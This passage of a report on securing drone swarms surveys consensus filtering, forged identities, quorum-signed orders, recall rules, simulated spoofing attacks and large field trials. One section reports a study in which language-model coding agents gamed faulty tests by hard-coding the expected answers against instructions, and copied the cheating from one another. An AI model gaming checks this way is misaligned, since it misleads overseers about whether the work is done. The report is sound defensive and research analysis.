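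LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group includes a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. They prove that the honest drones will agree if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest drone has more than F false neighbours. To see why, suppose the swarm has split into drones with high headings and drones with low ones. Some drone in one of the groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. That drone discards at most F of their headings as too extreme, and at most F of the rest are false, so at least one honest outside heading remains to pull it towards the others.

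Under this condition, every drone must receive information from at least 2F + 1 others: three to tolerate one false neighbour and 21 to tolerate ten. The five drones in full contact are exactly 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the extra links as the tradeoff for a rule that is practical to compute.

With enough links, the filter reaches the classical limit. If false drones can send different headings to different neighbours, the network of honest drones must be (F + 1)-robust, a condition that LeBlanc and colleagues credit to Vaidya, Tseng and Liang. When every drone hears every other, the network's robustness is half the number of drones, rounded up. If 33 of a hundred drones are false, the 67 honest ones are 34-robust, which is just enough. If 34 are false, the other 66 are only 33-robust and would need to be 35-robust. If each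 false drone has to broadcast the same heading to everyone, another of the paper's theorems raises the limit to 49 false drones. Both limits require all hundred drones to hear each other, so each must take in 99 headings per round.

In a sparser mesh, even measuring the network's robustness is hard. The direct method checks every pair of non-overlapping groups of drones, and a hundred drones have about 2.6 × 10^47 such pairs. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) calls this check computationally prohibitive for large networks. It proposes that each member keep giving some weight to its starting value, so that the members no longer agree exactly but the error has a known limit.

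Designers can avoid checking whether a network is robust by building it in a way that guarantees robustness. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a small r-robust network remains r-robust as it grows if each new member listens to at least r existing ones. To tolerate one compromised neighbour, a designer could start with five drones in full contact and have each later drone listen to three drones already in the network. The drones will lose some of these links in flight, but the uncompromised ones still converge if the network becomes robust again often enough. Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that drones need fewer links if they relay headings from beyond their immediate neighbours.

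The theorems are about as certain as mathematics gets. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used a computer proof checker to verify the filter's main conditions. It is still uncertain whether a real swarm meets those conditions.

### Drones that don't exist

All these limits assume that each identity in the mesh belongs to a separate drone. In a *Sybil attack*, one transmitter poses as many members. If F = 1, a single compromised drone that invents one companion can defeat the filter. Forged members can also make a poorly connected network look well connected. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) simulated 20 real robots with up to 20 forged ones and warned that this creates a false sense of security.

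Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, detect forged identities from the radio signal. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls and other objects, so its strength varies with direction in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's position. A robot with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can measure this pattern by rotating in place. Identities that share a transmitter produce nearly the same pattern even when their claimed positions differ, so the receiver gives them little weight.

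In indoor experiments with two quadcopters and ten ground robots, the method detected forged identities 96 percent of the time. When more than three-quarters of the apparent clients were forged, the robots serving them were still only 3 centimetres from their best positions on average. But the guarantee is probabilistic, and the analysis assumes that each attacker has one antenna. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) argues that counting types of member instead of identities can give certainty, because forged copies of a member carry the same digital signature and so count as one type.

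Gil and colleagues designed their method for groups that robots often join and leave, where handing out keys is difficult. They cite John Douceur's 2002 result that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible in practice. An armed force can usually act as that authority by registering every drone before launch and giving each its own key. This is probably better for a military swarm, but whoever controls the register can enrol drones that don't belong.

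A properly registered drone can later be compromised, and registration can't detect this. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that a swarm manager mix small tests into the real work, such as sending a drone quickly to a certain place, and judge the drone by its delay and accuracy. This makes the manager another central point, and an intruder who captured it could presumably have uncompromised drones expelled and keep the compromised ones.

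### Orders with a valid signature

None of these methods stops a false order sent from a captured console, because the order has a valid signature and every uncompromised drone accepts it. Lamport and colleagues' first condition requires all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order even when the commander is a traitor, so a swarm that is better at agreeing also follows a false order more completely.

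One simple precaution is to use public-key signatures. The station signs orders with a private key, and each drone carries only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. An intruder who takes apart a wrecked drone therefore finds no key that can sign orders as the station. Lamport and colleagues also recommend numbering signed messages so that an intruder can't record a genuine order and resend it the next day. Signatures are only as strong as their cryptography, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found by AI that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme, though it affected no production systems.

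Even with sound cryptography, one console still controls the whole fleet. Designers can change that in at least four ways, each of which makes it harder for the rightful commander to redirect or recall the swarm.

| Arrangement for 100 drones | What an intruder must seize to redirect all of them | Speed of lawful retasking | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signing console | The console | One order | One order |
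| Quorum of three out of five | Three consoles | As fast as the third approval | Three approvals, unless recall has an easier rule |
| Ten cells with separate keys | Ten consoles | Ten orders | Cell by cell |
| Limits fixed before launch | One console for targets inside the limits, or the system that loads the limits for any others | One order inside the limits, a new launch outside them | One order, if the limits always allow return |
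| No inbound link | The system that loads the mission, before launch | A new launch | None |

The simplest version of **quorum tasking** gives five officers separate keys and has each drone check for three valid signatures. Another version splits one key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two parties act together, the method sets the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis and gives each party a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point is consistent with every possible key. For a quorum of three, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to determine, such as a parabola.

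*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) uses this method to sign orders for a drone swarm. An intruder with one share too few has only a negligible chance of forging an order, even with unlimited computing power, so a breakthrough in code-breaking would not weaken the scheme. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, each of 20 receivers could check an order in about 0.15 seconds.

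But a single dealer creates all the keys in that version, so an intruder who captured the dealer before launch could forge orders alone. Wright and colleagues also give a version without a dealer, in which checking took about two seconds with five signers. Both versions use each key only once, and signature size grows with the square of the number of receivers. For a hundred drones at the security setting used in the tests, each signer would send a million short codes, or 4 megabytes if each code is 32 bits long. Checking three ordinary signatures looks more practical for a fleet of that size.

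Computing is unlikely to be the main delay. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that waiting for supervisors to respond may take longer than the cryptography. In the simulations in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), the swarm always missed its target when approval arrived 20 seconds late. Officers could approve whole classes of orders in advance, but *AuthGuard-R* recommends this only for low-risk actions. It would tie each high-risk approval to one robot, one version of the mission and an expiry time, because an intruder could reuse a broader approval.

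The size of the quorum also affects how easily an enemy can block new orders to the swarm. If three of five consoles must approve an order, an enemy has to seize three to redirect the drones, or destroy three to stop anyone from retasking them. Requiring all five approvals would make capture harder, but losing any one console would then leave the swarm unable to change its mission.

If ten officers each hold the keys to a separate cell of ten drones, a commander who wants to move all hundred needs all ten officers to act. They can act at the same time, so this may be faster than collecting approvals one after another. But if one console is lost, no other console can recall its ten drones. And if the officers' software automatically forwards whatever headquarters sends, headquarters again controls the whole fleet from a single point.

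The cells need separate task lists as well as separate keys. If all the drones bid in one auction, an intruder who controls one cell can post a high-value task and draw in drones from the other nine. But separation weakens the defence against compromised drones. Without signatures, a single group of a hundred drones can tolerate 33 compromised members wherever they are, while a cell of ten can tolerate only three. An intruder who compromised four drones in the same cell could stop that cell from reaching agreement.

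Before launch, operators can give a drone a boundary, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time, and program it to reject any order that breaks these limits, even if the signature is valid. Within the limits, one console still commands the whole fleet, so an intruder who controls it can move the drones between two valleys if the boundary includes both. Tighter limits restrict the commander as much as the intruder, so this approach suits missions that are unlikely to change much, such as guarding a port.

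The limits also need something to enforce them. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulations, a safety check prevented all collisions when a separate component applied it, but none when compromised software did. Enforcing a boundary also depends on the drone knowing its own position, and an enemy can mislead it by imitating satellite navigation signals. Enforcing an expiry time depends on an accurate clock.

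If a swarm accepts no outside messages after launch, an attacker can't send it a false order directly. The attacker would have to get into the system that loads the missions, falsify what the drones sense or, if the drones still communicate with each other, compromise some of them. But a commander who learns a minute after launch that the target area is full of refugees can't recall or redirect the drones either.

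### Keeping the power to recall

A designer can make recall easier than retasking. Drones could require three approvals for a new mission but only one for an order to return home. An intruder with one console could then end the mission but not redirect it. This seems a good tradeoff for an armed swarm, since a wasted flight is usually less harmful than an intruder controlling a hundred armed drones. During an attack, though, the enemy might only want to send the defenders' drones home.

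The landing site has to be fixed before launch for this to work. If a recall order can name the landing site, it works as a new mission order, and one approval is enough to send the whole fleet to an intruder. Other ways of stopping a swarm need protection too. Borghoff and colleagues found that anyone who could interfere with the clock on a vehicle's safety system could keep a healthy vehicle on the ground.

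Recall also depends on the radio link. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a lieutenant can't obey a loyal commander who can't reach him. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the drones should do when they hear nothing. If the drones go home when their orders haven't been renewed for ten minutes, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the radio. If they carry on, an enemy who has redirected them can jam the radio to prevent a recall. An expiry time is a compromise, since the drones keep working through brief jamming but eventually stop. It also limits how long a mistake or a capture can last.

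### When failures aren't independent

A quorum is most useful if its members fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of taking over each of five consoles during a campaign. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing three or more consoles is about 0.9 percent. Now suppose half of each console's 10 percent risk comes from a flaw in software that all five share, so that an intruder who finds the flaw takes over all of them. The chance of losing three or more rises to about 5.1 percent. Adding consoles with the same software would barely reduce it, because the shared flaw alone accounts for 5 percentage points.

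Shared software increases the risk to the cells even more. If each of ten consoles has a 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion if the risks are independent, and about 5 percent if the consoles share the software flaw.

The limits on false drones have the same weakness. LeBlanc and colleagues prove what happens when no honest drone has more than F false neighbours, but they don't show that an intruder will stay within that limit. Drones of the same model usually run the same software, so an intruder who finds a way into one of them by radio can probably get into all 100, which is more than the 33 the swarm could tolerate.

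A large honest majority does not always protect a swarm whose drones copy each other. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, model drones that imitate their neighbours when reporting whether a target is present. False drones can lead honest ones to repeat a wrong report, so a central station that counts votes is no longer counting independent observations. In the model, misinformation can overwhelm the majority once the false drones reverse their reports more than half the time, whatever their share of the swarm. Majority voting and reputation scores then fail completely. The result applies only to drones that imitate each other, not to those that average.

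Designers can make joint failures less likely by using different software on different consoles and drones, but they then have to build and maintain several versions. The people who approve orders also need to be independent of one another. Five officers who look at the same falsified video, or rely on the same AI system to interpret it, may all approve the same false order even if no intruder has seized any of their consoles.

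## Laboratory and simulation tests of compromised swarms

The theorems on filtering and voting deal with one value at a time, such as a heading. A drone must also avoid trees, walls and other drones, and a false message that barely changes the swarm's heading can still cause a crash. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in simulation, with a few experiments on small robots.

### Crashes that start with another drone

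In *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), Jung, Ahad and colleagues looked for flaws in published swarm software. They found 46 programs, of which 26 would run, and chose four in which the drones really cooperated. Simulated swarms of 4 to 15 drones flew missions while outside drones got in their way without ramming them. A mission failed if a swarm member crashed or the job took about twice as long as usual. In 24 hours of testing on each program, the team found 42 flaws, all of which the programs' developers confirmed.

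Some of these were ordinary bugs. One search program, which assigned tasks by bidding, could give a task to a drone that had already crashed, and the search then waited indefinitely for that drone to finish. Changing ten lines of code fixed this. A consensus swarm can reassign a lost drone's work only if its programmers included that step. In another program, a drone that fell far behind was pulled towards the others so strongly that it flew into a wall. Limiting the pull prevented the crash but often left the swarm stuck, so the program needed a second fix. *RSFuzz* (2024) continued this kind of testing, choosing each new disturbance based on how well the swarm was following its rules of behaviour.

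Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) studied swarms in which one drone receives false satellite navigation signals and passes its wrong position on to the others as if it were correct. Each drone balances reaching the destination, avoiding obstacles and staying in formation. If a neighbour seems to drift away, a drone may follow it to keep the formation and hit an obstacle it would otherwise have missed. The drone with the false position doesn't crash, which makes the cause hard to find.

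In their extended study, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman tested two flocking methods, one of them from Vásárhelyi's team. They simulated 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error. No mission had a collision without spoofing. The table gives the share of missions in which their tool found a way for one drone's false position to make another drone crash or get stuck.

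| Flocking method | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vásárhelyi's team | 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vásárhelyi's team | 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber and Murray | 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber and Murray | 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The first method prioritizes keeping formation over avoiding collisions, and the second does the opposite. The second method didn't solve the problem, because drones stopped or swerved to avoid obstacles and ran into each other instead.

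The tool searched for the most harmful case, so these percentages are not the chance that a random fault causes a crash. An earlier version found problems in 49 percent of five-drone missions when it searched this way, but in only 8 percent when it chose the drones and timing at random. The effect of swarm size is also hard to interpret. All the swarms started in areas of similar size, so the larger ones were more crowded. The tool also had 210 combinations of faulty drone and victim to try with 15 drones, but only 20 with five.

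Methods for reaching agreement despite compromised drones don't help here, because every drone receives the same false position and they all agree on it. Detectors on single drones usually ignore errors below ten metres, which look like normal satellite navigation error. Yao and colleagues recommend checking positions against other sensors and tuning the flocking rules to allow for position errors, but they tested neither.

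*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* tested attacks on small Crazyflie drones and in two simulators. A single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide, and the tests revealed five design flaws in two collision-avoidance methods. An intruder with this ability can disrupt a swarm's mission but is still far from being able to assign it a new one.

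### Limiting the influence of liars

Moving robots keep losing the links that the filter for extreme headings needs. In 2017, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues, in *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, proposed that the robots control their own links. Checking robustness exactly takes too long in flight, so they used a quicker measure called algebraic connectivity, which is higher for networks that are harder to split. If it exceeds 4F, the filter is safe against F lying robots. The robots move to strengthen their links until the measure passes that threshold, then agree on a heading and fly.

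For a swarm of a hundred drones to tolerate ten that send false data, the quicker test requires each drone to have at least 41 neighbours, while the exact condition for the filter to work requires only 21. Drones that have to stay close enough together to keep 41 neighbours can't search a wide valley.

In the 2017 simulations, the hostile robots lied about their headings but still flew as the group had agreed. Saulnier and colleagues justified this by saying that other robots can easily detect and ignore strange movements. The later position-error tests make that less convincing, because a deviation of a few metres can look normal and still cause a crash. Researchers have since run 20 trials of a similar controller on real robots, which kept enough links to agree on a heading while avoiding obstacles and each other. Their analysis found that large obstacles and narrow corridors can force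 the robots to choose between keeping those links and making progress.

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a system in which false reports cost robots tokens. In the tests, up to 24 real ground robots and more than 100 simulated ones drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what fraction was white. Each robot kept a copy of a shared ledger, a blockchain like the one behind Bitcoin, and updated it when it met another robot.

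Robots spent tokens to submit estimates. A program on the ledger returned tokens for good estimates but not for bad ones, so robots that kept submitting false estimates ran out of tokens and lost their influence. No person or central computer had to step in. The same laboratory later applied ledgers to shared map-making and machine learning.

Since no robot knows the right answer in advance, a program like this can check each estimate only by comparing it with the others. If most of the estimates were false, the honest robots would run out of tokens. Like the filter, the ledger does not protect against a false order from the operator.

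### When honest drones repeat a lie

Ren and colleagues modelled a swarm of drones that imitate one another, in which most reports became false. Their main tests simulated 500 drones, each linked to ten others and reporting targets to a ground station. Each drone's own sensor was wrong 10 percent of the time.

If a third of the drones are hostile and reverse four out of five of their reports, the model's formulas imply that about 62 percent of all reports are wrong once the copying has settled down. A majority vote at the station was right at first but failed within about two rounds. Over the whole test it was right only 0.13 percent of the time, far worse than chance. Reputation scores failed too, because a drone's score rose when it agreed with the station's earlier verdicts, which were wrong.

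The proposed defence has the station predict how far the false information has spread. If the drones are more likely to be wrong than right, the station treats a report of a target as evidence that there isn't one. This gave the right answer at least 99.95 percent of the time against the same kind of attack. Accuracy stayed above 99 percent even when the station's estimates of the number of hostile drones and how often they gave false information were both off by 20 percent.

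This high accuracy is less impressive because the simulated drones behave much as the station's equations predict. Those equations assume that hostile drones send false reports at a constant rate, but an intruder could vary that rate.

It would probably be better if the drones did not copy each other at all. If the honest drones in this example reported what they sensed, only about 31 percent of all reports would be wrong, and an ordinary majority vote would work. Even with no hostile drones, copying made the majority vote no more accurate than a coin toss. The defence also depends on one ground station to interpret every report, so an intruder who captured the station could control what the swarm's commander believes is in the valley.

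### Expelling a compromised member

If the other members can identify the one sending false information, they can ignore it. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) compares central and decentralized ways of doing this in a simulated neighbourhood energy system rather than a drone swarm. Software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and exchange messages to plan how the neighbourhood can best use its own power.

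At step 20, one agent starts sending false power values, and at step 36 the controllers respond. The central controller sends every agent a new communication plan that leaves out the compromised agent. In the decentralized version, a controller warns its agent's neighbours, which stop dealing with the compromised agent and warn their own neighbours.

| | Central controller | Decentralized controllers |
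| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the power plan after expulsion | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| Time needed to compute a plan | Normal throughout | Normal throughout |
| Messages after the response begins | Normal | Occasional peaks above normal |
| Handing over the expelled agent's work | Possible in principle | Difficult, because local controllers know too little |

Neither design was clearly faster, but the comparison didn't measure how long the news took to reach every agent, which could matter a great deal in a drone swarm. In a ring of a hundred drones, a warning from one neighbour of a compromised drone would need 98 rounds to reach the other neighbour, because the shorter route goes through the compromised drone. A central controller in direct radio contact with all the drones could warn them all at once.

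The decentralized design was also partly centralized, because in both tests Frost and Nieße assumed a mix of central and local monitoring to spot the compromised agent. They had found in earlier work that monitoring each agent separately detected false values best, but only if the monitor could read the contents of messages.

A captured central controller, like the swarm manager that sets tests for its drones, could expel honest agents. In the decentralized version, one compromised controller could start a false accusation that spreads through the whole system, because agents act on a warning when they receive it. A designer could require several independent accusations before an expulsion, but removing a real intruder would then take longer. The simulations included no false accusations.

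### Fencing in a hijacked drone

A compromised drone can still fly away with its weapon or camera after the other drones start ignoring its messages. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026), in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, propose containing it by using its own collision avoidance. They assume that an intruder controls where the drone tries to go but can't switch off the separate safety layer that pushes it away from nearby aircraft. The other drones, called defenders, position themselves so that these pushes keep it inside a permitted area or move it towards a chosen destination.

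In each time step, the hijacked drone moves by the sum of the intruder's command and the defenders' combined push. The defenders know how far a command can move the drone but not which command is coming, so they need positions that work against every possible command. The simulation has five defenders and one hijacked drone on a flat map. The permitted area is a moving disc with a radius of 1.15 units, and the intruder can move the drone up to 0.07 units per step. If the disc stood still and the defenders did nothing, the drone could get from the centre to the outside in 17 steps. Once the drone reaches the edge, the defenders have to push it inwards by at least 0.07 units per step to guarantee that it stays inside.

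Petruzziello and colleagues compare a central planner, which knows every position, with two distributed versions in which the defenders estimate the total push by exchanging messages with their neighbours. They prove that the average gap between the distributed method's performance and the planner's shrinks towards zero over time if conditions change slowly enough and the estimation errors stay small. But the proof assumes that the planning problem is convex, which roughly means that small improvements always lead to the best solution, and they acknowledge that the real problem may not be. Drones could also escape occasionally even when average performance is good, and a single escape may be enough for an armed drone to do harm.

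The simulation supports the method in a very favourable case. The defenders can command moves almost three times as long as the intruder can, they already know which drone is hijacked, and every run uses the same random seed. The method also fails if the intruder can replace the drone's flight software and turn off collision avoidance. It still seems worth testing on real drones, because it needs no working radio link to the hijacked one. However, an intruder who controls several drones might be able to herd an uncompromised one in the same way.

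### Misconduct that spreads by example

Expulsion and containment work best if the problem is confined to one member. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents, in this case language models writing code rather than drones, pick up misconduct from each other. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

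Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In another, where teams shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the end.

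Rejecting the bad work was not enough to stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that later saw them in the record also cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Expelling a compromised agent may therefore come too late if the others can still read its work.

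The results varied a lot between models and tasks. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so some agents may have copied the cheat because it worked rather than because others seemed to approve.

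A drone that only averages headings can't pick up habits this way. The risk is greater for swarms in which language models plan missions or approve orders and can read each other's work. If five AI systems form a quorum and each sees the others' votes, one mistaken approval might lead the others to approve too. It would be safer to have them vote without seeing each other's answers.

### Small groups, good radios and honest operators

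The flight simulations that test for crashes use at most 15 drones. Ren and colleagues simulate 500, but those drones only exchange reports and never have to avoid each other. The simulated radio conditions are also much better than those in a war. In the flocking simulations, link quality depends only on distance, and the containment method assumes that the defenders' network stays connected. Jamming would remove links that the filter, the warnings and the containment method all need. It might also slow the spread of a lie, so it's unclear how much worse a real swarm would do.

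Engineers can prove that a software flaw exists by replaying the mission that failed, but testing can't prove that no flaws remain. Fixes can also interfere with each other. When Jung and colleagues applied all their repairs to one program at once, two of the repairs conflicted until the team adjusted the settings by hand.

None of these experiments includes a hostile operator, which is their biggest gap. The attacker controls a member of the swarm, disturbs the swarm from outside or feeds it false data, and the operator is either honest or absent.

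Researchers could give testers valid credentials for one console and ask them to redirect the swarm. The researchers could then count how many drones change course under each control arrangement (a single console, a quorum or separate cells) and time how long the rightful officers take to regain control. A dozen cheap drones would probably be enough, because the test is mainly about who can approve an order.

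## Field trials of large swarms

In a swarm of real vehicles, batteries run down, radios interfere with each other, and someone has to carry every drone to the launch site. Trials with fifty or more vehicles show which designs cope with these conditions and how a person's orders reach the fleet. In the best-documented trials, the vehicles steered themselves but took their tasks from one small team on the ground.

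### Fifty aircraft and one broadcast

On 27 August 2015, a team from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once over Camp Roberts. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), the aircraft flew in two groups of 25, performed basic leader-follower manoeuvres and needed only two operators. The team's previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30.

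Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016), in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, explain how they kept the control team small. In earlier tests with conventional ground stations, operators could not handle more than five or six aircraft. The researchers divided the work by function, rather than following the traditional approach of adding operators and giving each a group of five to ten aircraft. A "swarm operator" told the aircraft what to do, and a "swarm monitor" watched their health.

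An intruder at the swarm operator's console could also have redirected all 50 aircraft, compared with at most ten under the traditional arrangement. The second person was no safeguard against this because they monitored for faults and did not approve orders.

The operator usually broadcast each order to many or all of the aircraft at once. The order stated the goal, and the aircraft divided the tasks among themselves. They communicated through ordinary Wi-Fi radios in a network without a hub. A computer on each aircraft, about as powerful as a smartphone, turned the order into waypoints for the autopilot.

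For leader-follower flight, every aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second and chose the highest aircraft in its group as its leader. The aircraft compared reported altitudes, so unless they checked the reports, a compromised aircraft could have become the leader by reporting a false altitude, without having to climb. It could then have led its group off course, although new orders would still have come from the ground.

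Lost messages could also upset the choice of leader, since an aircraft that doesn't receive messages from the highest member of its group will follow another. Each aircraft sent ten reports every second, and before the first launch the others generally received six to ten of them. Once 25 were flying, almost no messages passed between them and the aircraft still on the ground. With all 50 in the air, aircraft received messages from the other group, but less reliably than from their own. Chung and colleagues think distance was the likely cause.

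The crew prepared 68 aircraft to be sure of having 50. Launching them took just over 28 minutes, and a battery lasted about 50 minutes, so all 50 aircraft were in the air together for only nine minutes and 45 seconds. One aircraft behaved strangely, and the crew landed it manually and launched a replacement. Every aircraft had two extra radio links for debugging and emergencies. These are a sensible precaution, but they also give an outsider two more ways to try to take over an aircraft.

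### A swarm with no leader

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, in a test that the US Department of Defense announced the following January. The drones were small enough to leave the jets through flare dispensers, and they withstood ejection at six-tenths of the speed of sound. The department said they showed collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing".

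William Roper, who directed the office that ran the test, said that every Perdix communicated with every other, so "the swarm has no leader" and could adapt when drones joined or left. He also stressed that humans would always be in the loop in the department's future networks. The announcement contained no information about who gave these 103 drones their tasks, or whether anyone could change them after release. The test is therefore evidence that about a hundred drones can coordinate without a leader, but not that a swarm can operate without a central source of orders.

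### One goal, two radio networks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots that could operate in towns. Northrop Grumman built a complete system called RISE, and a team led by Raytheon BBN built another called CCAST. Both were designed for one person to direct such a swarm. The teams tested them in mock towns on US military bases. The last tests were at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings.

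Printed tags represented enemy fighters, bombs and other things of interest. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could "disable" a robot that got too close. This tested whether a swarm could carry on after losing members, but not whether it could withstand jamming or false orders.

RISE started with ordinary Wi-Fi access points. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) reports that the team had to survey each site and bring power and a network connection to every access point before a mission. Even then, the concrete buildings created large dead zones where robots couldn't reach any access point. The team switched to mesh radios so that a robot behind a building could send its messages through another robot.

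The mesh fixed the coverage, but the messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots on it. RISE was using the standard software that comes with ROS 2, a popular toolkit for programming robots. The radios shared the same frequencies, and when many transmitted at once, so many messages were lost and re-sent that the network became practically unusable. The team worked on the problem with the supplier's engineers but still couldn't run hundreds of robots together, so it wrote a replacement.

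The new software saves airtime in two ways. First, a sender transmits each message once to a whole group instead of sending separate copies to 200 or more robots. Second, the software does not resend routine messages that get lost. If a message that has to arrive is lost, the receiver detects a gap in the numbering and requests the missing message.

CCAST's vehicles communicated through a central base station over LTE, a mobile-phone standard, and needed a clear line of sight to the station. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, acknowledge that vehicles periodically lost contact and that the LTE network failed during some shifts. Even two vehicles side by side could exchange positions only if both were connected to the base station. Taranta and colleagues note that the CCAST team itself had identified this as a collision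 risk.

CCAST relied less on the hub for steering. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain that a central program called the dispatcher chose vehicles for each task and passed each vehicle's position to the others, but each vehicle planned its own path. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes rovers in the same programme that also decided for themselves how to spread over an area. Their user still sent commands to the whole group from one interface, through Raytheon BBN's software and a local LTE network.

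The table compares the two systems at Fort Campbell, leaving out simulated vehicles.

| | RISE | CCAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles available | 274 | 183 |
| Largest run | 174 (84 air, 90 ground) | 140 (110 air, 30 ground) |
| People giving the swarm orders in that run | One | Two |
| Radio network | Mesh | LTE base station |
| What chooses the vehicles for a task | Central software, after the robots bid | Central dispatcher, by equipment and distance |
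| What steers each vehicle | Its own computer | Its own computer |

The difference in size doesn't show that a mesh is better than a hub. The CCAST team planned to bring 250 vehicles but had only 183, for reasons outside its control. The launch zone also could not have held 240 vehicles, because the team's safety rule required five metres between vehicles on the ground to allow for satellite navigation errors of up to five metres.

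CCAST's vehicles also had congestion problems when the radio network worked. During a shift on 16 November with no LTE outages, the team set out 91 vehicles and launched 74. In the first hour, aircraft were blocked more than 240 times, usually for less than 30 seconds. Although each vehicle planned its own path, the swarm still needed a commander who could see all of it, and who stepped in to nudge some vehicles and stop others.

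Adams and colleagues firmly conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, but many of the robots in their study were simulated. On the main days of the study, one commander supervised between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 virtual ones. Two commanders worked together on the run with 140 real vehicles. The CCAST results are therefore stronger evidence that one commander can supervise about 90 real vehicles than that one can supervise 100.

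For the last shifts, DARPA had both teams operate at the same time, each in its own half of the town. The teams shared their vehicles' positions but kept separate command systems, an arrangement similar to dividing a fleet into cells with separate keys. This suggests that two separately commanded swarms can work side by side while tracking each other's positions. Nobody tested whether an intruder in one system could have reached the other.

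### From a sketch to a moving robot

The route of an order through RISE shows how much the robots decided for themselves and how much they left to the centre. Suppose the operator wants aircraft to search part of the town:

1. The operator outlines the area on a map with a mouse and draws a circle, the symbol for an overhead scan. The operator can also set the altitude and the number of aircraft.
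2. A central program called PyC2 receives the order. It finds the outlined area nearest the symbol, divides it into smaller regions and creates a job for each one.
3. PyC2 announces the jobs over the mesh. Each robot replies with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors.
4. PyC2 compares the bids, chooses a robot for each job and sends out the assignments.
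5. Each chosen robot travels to its region. PyC2 can suggest a route, but the robot avoids obstacles on its own.

RISE's robots bid for tasks, as in a consensus auction, but PyC2 acts as the auctioneer and picks the winners, so the robots don't have to agree on them among themselves. According to Taranta and colleagues, RISE works this way because it makes clear which robots will take a task and needs fewer messages than an auction in which the robots keep comparing lists.

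At Fort Benning, Georgia, RISE also ran with a decentralized auction to assign tasks, built by another company, Heron Systems. The tasks still came from the operator, but a robot that had lost contact with the control station could take one on if it could reach other robots.

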